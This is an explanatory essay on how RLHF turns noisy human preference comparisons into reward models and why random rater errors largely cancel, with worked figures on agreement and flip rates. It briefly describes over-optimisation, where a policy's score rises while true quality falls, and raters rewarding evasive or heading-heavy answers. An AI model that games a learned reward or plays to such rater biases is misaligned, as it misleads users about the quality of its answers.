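# Why RLHF can work with noisy preference data: scale, quick human judgements and reward learning

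## How human comparisons become a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on human choices between their outputs. A person picks the better of two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict such picks, and the first model then learns to give answers that the second predicts people will pick. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, using Atari games and simulated robots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI then used it to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

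### One comparison, from prompt to policy

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why chopping onions makes people cry. Answer A explains in three plain sentences that cutting breaks the onion's cells, that this releases an irritating gas, and that the eyes water to wash it out. Answer B is twice as long, has headings and a cheerful tone, and wrongly attributes the tears to the smell. A paid rater reads both and picks A.

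Both answers came from the same model. Developers start with a base model, which has been trained to continue text from a very large corpus but not on human preferences. They usually fine-tune it next on demonstrations written by people (about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT) so that it answers questions. The model samples its words at random, so it can answer the onion question differently each time, and the rater saw two of those answers. The record of the comparison contains the prompt, the two answers and the winner, but not the rater's reason, so we can't tell from it whether the rater knew about the gas or just disliked the headings.

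A few tens of thousands of prompts with such records are enough to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a single score. The reward model is usually a language model too. Ouyang and colleagues took one with 6 billion parameters, removed the layer that predicts the next word, and trained it to output a number instead.

In the last step, the chatbot is called the policy, meaning the model being trained. It answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. No human reads these answers. The 31,000 prompts in this stage of InstructGPT's training had no human labels, so the human comparisons could affect the policy only through the reward model.

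### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Nobody ever tells the reward model what score the onion answer deserves. Training therefore needs an assumption that links scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

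Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one will beat the other. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged.

Say the reward model currently gives answer A 1.8 and answer B 0.6. The gap is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 77% of the time. The training loss for a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made:

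loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The rater chose A, so the loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26. If the rater had chosen B, it would have been −log 0.23, or about 1.46. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss, and each vote pulls on the gap with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the other outcome. A vote for A therefore widens the gap with a pull of 0.23, while a vote for B narrows it with a pull of 0.77. If 77 raters in 100 vote for A, the pulls balance and the gap stays at 1.2. The gap therefore comes to reflect how lopsided the vote is, even though no rater says how much better A is.

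Under the formula, mistakes almost disappear when the gap is very large, but real raters misclick even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which would lower the 77% above to about 74%.

The formula also assumes that one score per answer is enough. If so, the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C. Xing (2026) tested this in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* using about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and treated each of 32 chatbots as one item. Inconsistent cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, whereas sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5%. The assumption is therefore false, but the error is small for these aggregate votes, since the best single-score fit lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison.

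### The KL budget

A policy that simply chased the score would drift towards text unlike anything the raters had judged, where the reward model's numbers mean little. Developers therefore give it a KL budget, a limit on how far its output distribution may move from its starting point. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. In practice the limit is usually a penalty inside the reward, which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write as

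R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy, π₀ the model it started from, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. If training has made answer A four times as probable as it was under π₀, and β is 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × log 4, or about 0.28, and the answer's net reward falls from 1.8 to 1.52.

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a fixed target. One target was 8 nats (units of natural logarithm), which makes a typical answer about 3,000 times as probable as it was before training. Their answers were 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so this is a factor of about 1.4 per token.

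Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the human comparisons didn't cover everything that made the output good. If the penalty is too weak, it can lead to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

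### Why comparisons, and what one is worth

Human comparisons are useful when a goal is hard to write as a formula. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. If its reward were a simple formula over its sensor readings, the robot could usually satisfy the formula and leave the eggs unscrambled. For text, formulas already exist, such as ROUGE, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. But when Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries for ROUGE and, separately, for a reward model's score, people judged the summaries optimised for the reward model to be better.

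Demonstrations work when people can do the task themselves, but judging is usually easier than doing. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online RLHF textbook, counts this among the main reasons RLHF works so well. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in under an hour, a task that people probably couldn't have demonstrated.

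People give scores out of ten inconsistently, although scores would seem to carry more information than comparisons. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers estimated numbers (a person's age, the distance between two cities) and others only said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers converted the estimates into comparisons. Direct comparisons had the lower error rate in all seven experiments and also took less time. For distances between cities, the error was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for converted estimates. The gap was only 29% to 31% for rating advertising taglines, one of the tasks closest to judging prose, and "error" there could mean no more than disagreement between workers. For chatbot answers, the experiments are stronger evidence for the speed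 of comparisons than for their accuracy.

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. It carries less when the outcome is predictable. For example, a choice that goes one way 77% of the time carries about 0.78 bits. Ranking several answers at once helps less than you might expect from the number of pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers per prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs, but a full ranking of nine holds at most about 18.5 bits, because many of the pairs follow from others. Some collection forms also ask how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale such as one with eight points, but Lambert notes that developers usually reduce this to a binary signal before training.

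Comparisons don't record how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another, and this can matter. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) imagine two kinds of answer. Raters always value the first at 1. They value the second at 10 on 40% of occasions and at 0 on the rest, when they overlook its merits. The first kind wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, although the second is worth more on average.

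A label also gives at most one bit of information about quality. If raters cannot tell two answers apart and pick at random, each label has a full bit of entropy but gives no information about which answer is better. Xing distinguishes pairs that are "hard because close", where the answers are about equally good, from pairs that are "hard because hidden", where one is much better but the difference takes effort to find. Both produce votes near 50–50, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both a small gap in score.

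### Random error and shared error

When tired raters click on the wrong answer, their mistakes don't consistently favour one kind of answer. But if most raters take headings as a sign of care, their mistakes will favour answers with headings, and the reward model will learn to reward headings.

A tired rater's slip is a random error, meaning a wrong label whose direction is unrelated to the content of the answers. Many such errors tend to cancel out. A preference for headings is a shared error, also called systematic error or bias, which many raters make in the same direction. Casper and colleagues report a case in which raters who had to pick text that met certain constraints came to prefer evasive answers with little content.

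Errors that raters share are hard to detect from the training process alone. Xing shows that a consistent preference for a format can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, because it adds a fixed amount to the score of every answer in that format. The loss is then as low as it would be with unbiased raters, so the fit shows no sign of the bias.

### Three meanings of "generalise"

People who say that RLHF generalises may mean quite different things by it, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

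The most modest claim for a reward model is that it predicts new comparisons of the same kind as those it trained on. This is usually measured by accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the new raters' choices and 72.4% on choices by the raters who had supplied the training data. These figures are better than they look, because raters disagree with one another often enough to keep any model well below 100%.

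Reward models have a harder time scoring answers to unfamiliar kinds of prompt. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) trained reward models on growing portions of four public datasets. Accuracy rose on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, but on RewardBench, a general test that covers chat, reasoning and safety, more data often didn't improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) built a successor mostly from unreleased prompts, and the top models on the old test scored 20 or more points lower. Some of that drop comes from the format, since most of the new test involves picking the one right answer among four, where guessing scores only 25%. Fixed tests may also cover too little. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) drew instead on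 a large pool of unlabelled prompts and found systematic failures.

An accurate reward model does not guarantee that the policy will behave well after training, which is what users care about. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. If the answers the policy tends to write all score nearly the same, it gets almost no push towards the better ones, even when the order is correct. Their proof that a less accurate reward model can do better covers a simplified kind of policy, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) likewise reports that, among reward models that write out a verdict, the most accurate does not necessarily train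 the strongest policy. Accuracy still matters. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, the policy got worse when the reward came from untrained models that picked the preferred answer 43% to 52% of the time.

Policies can also handle tasks that were absent or rare in their training data. Stiennon and colleagues trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts, and it summarised news articles nearly as well as the human-written references without being trained on news. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though both were very rare in its fine-tuning data.

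### The puzzle

Lambert describes RLHF data as "capturing a broad and diverse function via extremely limited interactions". Each comparison carries at most one bit of information, many are hasty and some are wrong, yet the trained models behave usefully on requests that nobody rated. One possible explanation is that, with enough comparisons, the random errors cancel and the signal remains. Another is that quick judgements rest on simple features of an answer, which a reward model can learn easily. A third is that pretraining has already supplied the concepts, so the comparisons only have to select among them.

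## How the comparisons are made and how often they are wrong

Some RLHF comparisons are hasty, but others take several minutes. In the Atari and robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, raters spent 3 to 5 seconds on each comparison on average. For *WebGPT* (2021), in which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with citations, each comparison took raters about ten minutes.

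### From four seconds to ten minutes

Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked them to pick the one in which "better things happen". A sentence or two explained what "better" meant for each task. For the one-legged robot, it meant that its centre moved to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. For Atari games, the contractors first played the game for five minutes. They answered with the arrow keys and could also press "tie" or "can't tell". They produced 5,000 labels in about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

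To see how much the quick judgements hurt training, the researchers compared the human labels with labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, a human label was between half as useful as a program's label and equally useful. On most of the Atari games, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer program labels. The worst case was Qbert, where the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The 900 comparisons used to teach the one-legged robot to backflip took under four seconds each on average. However, the researchers made those comparisons themselves and knew exactly what they wanted, so we can learn little about contractors from the backflip.

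Text takes longer to judge. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post. The raters then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and screened them, partly on how often their rankings matched the researchers'. The contractors scored each answer's quality from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the answers.

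Instructions also determine what counts as a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling InstructGPT's training data, but to do the reverse in the final evaluations. A rater who preferred a very useful answer with a false detail could therefore be right when labelling training data and wrong in the evaluations.

Most of the *WebGPT* contractors had university degrees. They received a 17-page manual, passed a trial that the researchers checked by hand, and could consult the sources the model cited. Even in the much shorter instructions for one evaluation, the team told raters to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious.

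In an online argument about RLHF, a critic described the raters as workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who think for a few seconds. Jacob Hilton, one of the WebGPT researchers, replied that this was mostly wrong. He argued that the main practical difficulty of RLHF is getting people to reward the right thing at sufficient scale, and that researchers who settle for low-quality feedback do so to study other parts of the method. He estimated that collecting data more carefully than the critic described took about a third of the effort on WebGPT, or two thirds including the work on citations.

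The critic conceded that "seconds" should have been "minutes" and that the difference mattered, but still thought that contractors from Upwork or Scale AI (two common sources of raters) were much like Mechanical Turk workers. The critic considered it fair to describe raters as people with half an hour of training who think about each item for a few minutes. Hilton accepted only that "a few minutes" was less inaccurate. Hilton's objection is sound for WebGPT, but Anthropic's early data came from a process closer to the critic's description.

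### Anthropic's bet on the crowd

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers, most of them from Mechanical Turk, chatted with a model and saw two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest reply or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Anthropic mostly let them use their own intuitions of "helpful" and "harmful". It told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts. They often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

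Bai and colleagues chose this approach deliberately, because they expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. They selected workers by spot-checking their writing and did not filter them by the quality of their labels. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make the dataset about as useful for the effort as a smaller, more carefully checked one. But the crowd was rather small. When the researchers identified the most prolific workers, about 20 people had supplied some 80% of the data. If that share held for all of the roughly 162,000 comparisons, those workers made about 6,500 each on average, so one person's habits could affect thousands of labels.

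The researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, a rate they call poor. They suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

A rater may spend five minutes reading two answers and still judge their facts quickly. In *How RLHF actually works*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert describes labelling preference data. He did a batch every few months and found the latest one very hard, because each choice was between two coherent answers of several paragraphs and usually came down to style. Few preference datasets, if any, involve fact-checking throughout, so raters fall back on "gut intuitions" about whether a date is right.

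### From agreement rates to flip rates

For most comparisons there is no answer key, so researchers measure how often two raters choose the same answer. This agreement rate can be converted into an error rate under some strong assumptions. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that each rater independently picks the wrong one with probability η, the flip rate. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

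agreement = (1 − η)² + η²

Solving for η gives

η = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If each rater independently picks the wrong response with probability η, then (1 − 2η)² = 2(0.73) − 1 = 0.46, so η is about 0.16. This is well below the 27% disagreement rate because two raters disagree whenever either one errs alone.

We can also work out how much a label tells us about which answer is better. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one, a label with flip rate η carries

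1 + η log₂ η + (1 − η) log₂(1 − η)

bits. At η = 0.16 this comes to about 0.36 bits, so even in the ideal case it takes about three of these labels to supply as much information as one that is never wrong.

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement rate | Implied flip rate | Bits per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, rater with rater (Stiennon and colleagues) | 72% | 17% | 0.35 |
| Summaries, researcher with researcher (Stiennon and colleagues) | 73% | 16% | 0.36 |
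| InstructGPT, raters who made the training data (Ouyang and colleagues) | 72.6% | 16% | 0.36 |
| InstructGPT, new raters (Ouyang and colleagues) | 77.3% | 13% | 0.44 |
| Dialogue, crowdworker with researcher (Bai and colleagues) | 63% | 25% | 0.20 |

The last row assumes that Anthropic's researchers were wrong as often as the crowdworkers. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' flip rate would be 37%. InstructGPT's new raters, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with one another more often than the screened raters did. In the summary work, researchers agreed with one another no more often than the raters did, so disagreement doesn't come only from careless contractors.

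The formula also assumes that every pair is equally hard. If difficulty varies, the same agreement rate can occur with quite different amounts of error. For example, if 54% of pairs were toss-ups and raters never erred on the rest, two raters would still agree 73% of the time, but 27% of the labels would now be wrong (if even the toss-ups have a better answer). The average information per label would rise to 0.46 bits, because each label on an easy pair would carry a full bit.

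A result from Stiennon and colleagues helps to distinguish error from toss-ups. When they took the majority choice of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If all pairs were equally hard and everyone made independent errors at the same rate, it should have risen to about 78%. If all the disagreement came from toss-ups, it should have stayed at 72%, because a majority can't predict another person's arbitrary choice. The observed figure is much closer to 78%, so a good part of the disagreement seems to be error that more raters can outvote. But this is only one figure, from the part of the data with enough repeated labels, and a mixture of error and toss-ups would fit it as well. The researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, so some pairs were certainly harder than others.

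The formula's most important assumption is that raters make errors independently. If every rater made the same errors, they would always agree, and the formula would give a flip rate of zero. The figures also leave out some of the hardest pairs. Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons where the rater or the researcher was indifferent, and Bai and colleagues kept only those where the worker expressed more than the weakest preference.

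### Why the 39% noise estimate is probably too high

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports far more noise in some datasets, using Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that a model rates as unlikely given the rest of the data. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's comparisons, and 48% in SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. It flagged 6% in UltraFeedback, where an AI model rated the responses.

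Pan and colleagues train their reward models on single answers, each with its own label, whereas agreement rates concern pairs. The 48% for SHP is therefore not a flip rate for comparisons, which would make the labels little better than coin tosses. Their appendix describes how they prepared three of their datasets (they called an answer good if its rating was above the median) but does not cover HH-RLHF or SHP. They count 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, almost exactly twice the number of comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected, so each comparison most likely became two samples, with the chosen answer labelled good and the rejected one bad.

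Splitting pairs in this way creates apparent noise even if raters never make a mistake. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Suppose answer quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, answers are paired at random, and raters always choose the better one. An answer with quality 0.7 then wins 70% of its comparisons and is labelled "bad" in the other 30%. Averaged over all answers, a quarter of the labels contradict the best possible guess from the answer alone, although every comparison is correct. Cleanlab wouldn't flag exactly that quarter, but the example shows how large the effect can be.

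Pan and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. The three datasets with low estimates all have graded ratings, and Cleanlab flagged under 4% of the labels in one of them, HelpSteer, even though humans did the rating. The two datasets with high estimates consist of comparisons. The 39% and 48% are therefore not comparable to the flip rates of 13% to 25% in the table. A low estimate also doesn't prove that the labels are right. If an AI rater always favours long answers, its labels will be easy to predict and Cleanlab will flag few of them.

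### Slips, near-ties, tastes and invented opinions

Raters disagree for several reasons, but agreement rates count every disagreement as an error. The simplest reason is a slip, in which a rater misreads an answer or presses the wrong key. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper that asks whether RLHF data reflects real preferences, gives a likely example from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot replies. One person rated the same reply, which just repeated the user's message word for word, 1 out of 100 on one occasion and 47 on another. Slips may be quite common. When the researchers in the summary study discussed comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that one person had often missed something the other had seen, although people also give way in discussions.

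Raters also disagree when the two answers are nearly equivalent, and labelling such pairs is mostly wasted effort. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had three people sort 150 pairs from six datasets, and 26 were paraphrases, such as "Paris is the capital" and "The capital is Paris".

Differences in taste or values were a bigger problem. In 106 of the 150 pairs, the prompt had more than one correct answer. If somebody asks for the best season and the two answers are autumn and summer, raters can disagree without anyone making a mistake. The three people also estimated how many users out of ten would prefer each answer. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when there was one correct answer, but only 0.57 when there were several. Whether the answers were paraphrases made almost no difference. The sample is small, but the result makes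 sense, because a single label can't show whether nine people in ten would agree with it or only five. More labels would show how opinion divides, but they wouldn't reveal a right answer.

Some raters may have no opinion until someone asks for one. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research going back to Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which a person rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave a routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference, and that in another 14 the person had made one up on the spot from whatever came to mind. For example, someone gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model,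 perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. These shares describe only the inconsistent ratings, and they depend on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly have preferences about.

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The prompts included three pairs that meant the same thing in different words, and in 16.7% of cases a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also rated harm 13 points higher on average.

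If inconsistent raters are more permissive, their errors are biased in one direction and won't cancel out. But part of this result may come from the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing raters at random would also change some close verdicts. And these are scores for single items, which people tend to give less consistently than comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be a more direct task, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. Their evidence is therefore strongest for questions about values and harm, and much weaker for a case like the onion answers, where one explanation is wrong.

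### Professional raters and AI raters

Data collection has become more professional since these early projects. Lambert wrote in 2026 that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. A laboratory typically agrees detailed instructions with a vendor and receives the comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks. A contract of around $500,000 counts as small. The laboratory expects to throw away more of the early batches, while the raters are still learning what it wants, and hopes the model will improve by the fourth or fifth week. Demand for mathematics and coding data is so high that laboratories must book the work weeks ahead. They can't easily stockpile comparisons, because the data works best when the answers come from the current family of models.

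Few of the details are public. According to Lambert, no open model has yet been released with all of its human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The agreement rates above date from 2020 to 2022 and may not hold for today's specialist raters.

Many new teams avoid the expense by using AI raters, and Lambert says that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown. AI raters can be more consistent than individual crowdworkers. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, compared OpenAI's model o3 with 468 crowdworkers on 900 replies, each rated by about five crowdworkers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, o3 scored 0.58 against the crowd's average rating, while individual crowdworkers averaged 0.32 against the mean rating of the others.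 These scores measure only agreement with the crowd, so sharing the crowd's mistakes would also raise o3's score. The researchers also looked at cases where o3 and the crowd disagreed, and tended to side with o3. They suggest that the crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge or time.

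## Why random errors cancel out

If random errors are equally common whatever the answers contain, they move every preference closer to an even split but don't reverse any. A reward model can still learn the right order from such labels, though it needs more of them.

### Flips shrink the margin and keep the order

Let p be the probability that a rater who never slips would choose answer A over answer B, and let η be the flip rate. The recorded label favours A either when the rater prefers A and the label is right, or when the rater prefers B and the label is flipped. Adding the two cases gives

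P(label favours A) = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

and subtracting one half from both sides gives

P(label favours A) − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½)

As long as η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive. So if raters who made no slips would favour A, the noisy labels also favour A, but by a smaller margin.

In the onion example, 77% of raters chose answer A. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, that share falls to 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.77, a little over 63%. A still wins, but the score gap that fits the votes drops from 1.2 to 0.55.

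| Flip rate | A 77% vote becomes | A gap of 1.2 becomes | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 0.92 | about 1.6 times |
| 25% | 63% | 0.55 | 4 times |
| 30% | 61% | 0.44 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 55% | 0.22 | 25 times |
| 45% | 53% | 0.11 | 100 times |

Flips also distort the scores slightly. At a flip rate of 25%, no vote can be more lopsided than 75 to 25, so the score gap inferred from it can't exceed about 1.1. Suppose A truly beats B by 4 points and B beats C by 4. The gaps inferred from the noisy votes are then about 1.05 for each of these pairs, but only 1.10 for A over C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between A and C should be the sum of the other two, or 2.10. No set of single scores fits all three votes exactly, although the order is still clear.

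### The price in data

The last column of the table follows from a standard argument about averages. Count each label as +1 if it favours A and −1 if it favours B. The average of n labels should come out at (1 − 2η)(2p − 1), give or take chance variation of about 1/√n. Flips shrink the first quantity by a factor of 1 − 2η and do almost nothing to the second. To make the signal stand out as clearly as before, √n has to grow by 1/(1 − 2η), so n has to grow by

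1 / (1 − 2η)²

At the 16% flip rate implied by agreement among InstructGPT's raters, the factor is only 2.2.

The fourfold figure is rough, and it works best when the vote would be close even without flips. If 77% of flip-free labels favor the right answer, a majority of 7 such labels picks it about 95% of the time. With 25% flips, matching that takes about 35 labels, or 5 times as many instead of 4. The multiple is higher still when all raters would agree without flips, which is why a label at a 16% flip rate carried only about a third of the information of a perfect one.

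If the flip rate is known, developers can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model:

corrected loss = [(1 − η) × loss(label as recorded) − η × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2η)

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss that correct labels would have given, so the margin returns to its proper size. But the correction can't recover the lost information. At η = 0.4 it multiplies the recorded loss by 3 and subtracts twice the reversed loss, so each label has a much larger and more erratic effect. At η = 0.5 the formula divides by zero. The guide puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%. InstructGPT's raters fall within that range, but Anthropic's early crowdworkers, with an implied rate of 25%, fall outside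 it.

### Why each pair needs only one label

Collecting 35 labels for every pair would be very expensive, and most preference datasets have just one. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) compares reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where 130 chatbots met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison. N answers therefore give N/2 comparisons, whereas estimating a separate score for each answer takes at least on the order of N log N.

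Reward models avoid this problem because they don't estimate each answer's score separately. They compute every score from features of the text with the same parameters, so a label on one pair changes the scores of all answers with similar features. Springall used this idea in 1973, writing Bradley–Terry scores as weighted sums of measured features, which makes it possible to predict how a team will do before it has played a match.

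Suppose a reward model can detect only two features: whether an answer addresses the question (truly worth 1.2 points) and whether it uses plain language (worth 0.4). There are 1,000 prompts, each with one pair of answers and one label. In 500 pairs the answers differ only in relevance, and in the other 500 only in plainness. Without labelling errors, raters would choose the relevant answer 77% of the time and the plain one 60% of the time. If 25% of the labels are flipped at random, these rates fall to 63% and 55%.

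Any single label is now weak evidence. On the relevance pairs, 37% of labels favour the irrelevant answer. But relevant answers should win about 317 of the 500 comparisons, give or take 11, so they will almost certainly win the majority. Plain answers should win about 275 of 500, also give or take 11, and would lose the majority in only about one in 75 such datasets. The reward model learns weights of roughly 0.55 for relevance and 0.20 for plainness.

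The reward model then scores a kind of pair that no rater has seen, with one relevant but stiff answer and one irrelevant but plain answer. It scores the relevant answer 0.35 higher. The true gap is 0.8, so the margin is too small, but the order is right.

When labels are scarce, weak preferences are the first to be misread. With only 100 pairs on plainness, the majority would favor the wrong side about 16% of the time, compared with 2% if no labels were flipped.

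Sharing features also means the two answers in a comparison don't need to have the same prompt. Sun and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model in place of human raters. Comparisons between answers to different prompts produced better reward models than the usual same-prompt comparisons, mostly because two answers to the same prompt tend to be too similar. The test didn't show whether people could judge such pairs reliably.

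### An older result with images

Before anyone applied RLHF to language models, machine-learning researchers knew that random errors could cancel out. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. About 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels had been random. Their best network still recognised over 90% of new digits. On a harder set of small photographs, accuracy was above 85% with 10 random labels for every correct one.

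Their explanation was that the random labels push the network in many directions and these pushes roughly cancel within each batch, leaving a small, consistent push from the correct labels.

We can also use their figures to check the square in the data formula. To reach 90% accuracy, they needed 2,000 clean labels (22,000 labels in all) with 10 random labels per clean one, and 10,000 clean labels (510,000 in all) with 50. The clean share fell by a factor of 4.6, so the formula predicts that the total should grow by a factor of 4.6², or about 21, and it grew by a factor of 23.

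Learning from digit labels tolerates more errors than learning from comparisons, however. A wrong digit label can be any of nine digits, so the correct digit may still be the most common label even when most labels are wrong. A comparison has only one wrong outcome, so the correct one is the most common only if fewer than half the labels are wrong. Rolnick and colleagues also concentrated the errors on particular wrong digits, and the networks performed well until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one. For comparisons, that corresponds to a flip rate of 50%.

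### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on preference data. They reversed a random share of the labels in their four public datasets and trained reward models from four language models, ranging from 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels reversed, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy on held-out comparisons. Fourteen of the sixteen combinations of language model and dataset kept at least 88%.

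These percentages overstate how much of the reward model's advantage over guessing remains, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If the peak accuracy was 70%, keeping 95% of it means an accuracy of about 67%, which preserves most of the advantage. Keeping 79% means about 55%, which loses about three quarters of it.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports absolute figures for one of the datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels, the accuracy of a small reward model with 86 million parameters fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of the labels swapped and fell to 50% with half swapped.

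The model's 61% accuracy partly reflects noise in the original labels. When two independent sources of noise flip labels, their values of 1 − 2η multiply, where η is the flip rate. If 25% of the HH-RLHF labels were already wrong at random, swapping 30% of all the labels at random gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is a true flip rate of 40%. If a quarter of the test labels are also wrong, a perfect reward model would score only 75%, and one that scored 61% would be right about 72% of the time. So if the 25% estimate is correct, this small model ranked most pairs correctly after training on labels that were wrong 40% of the time.

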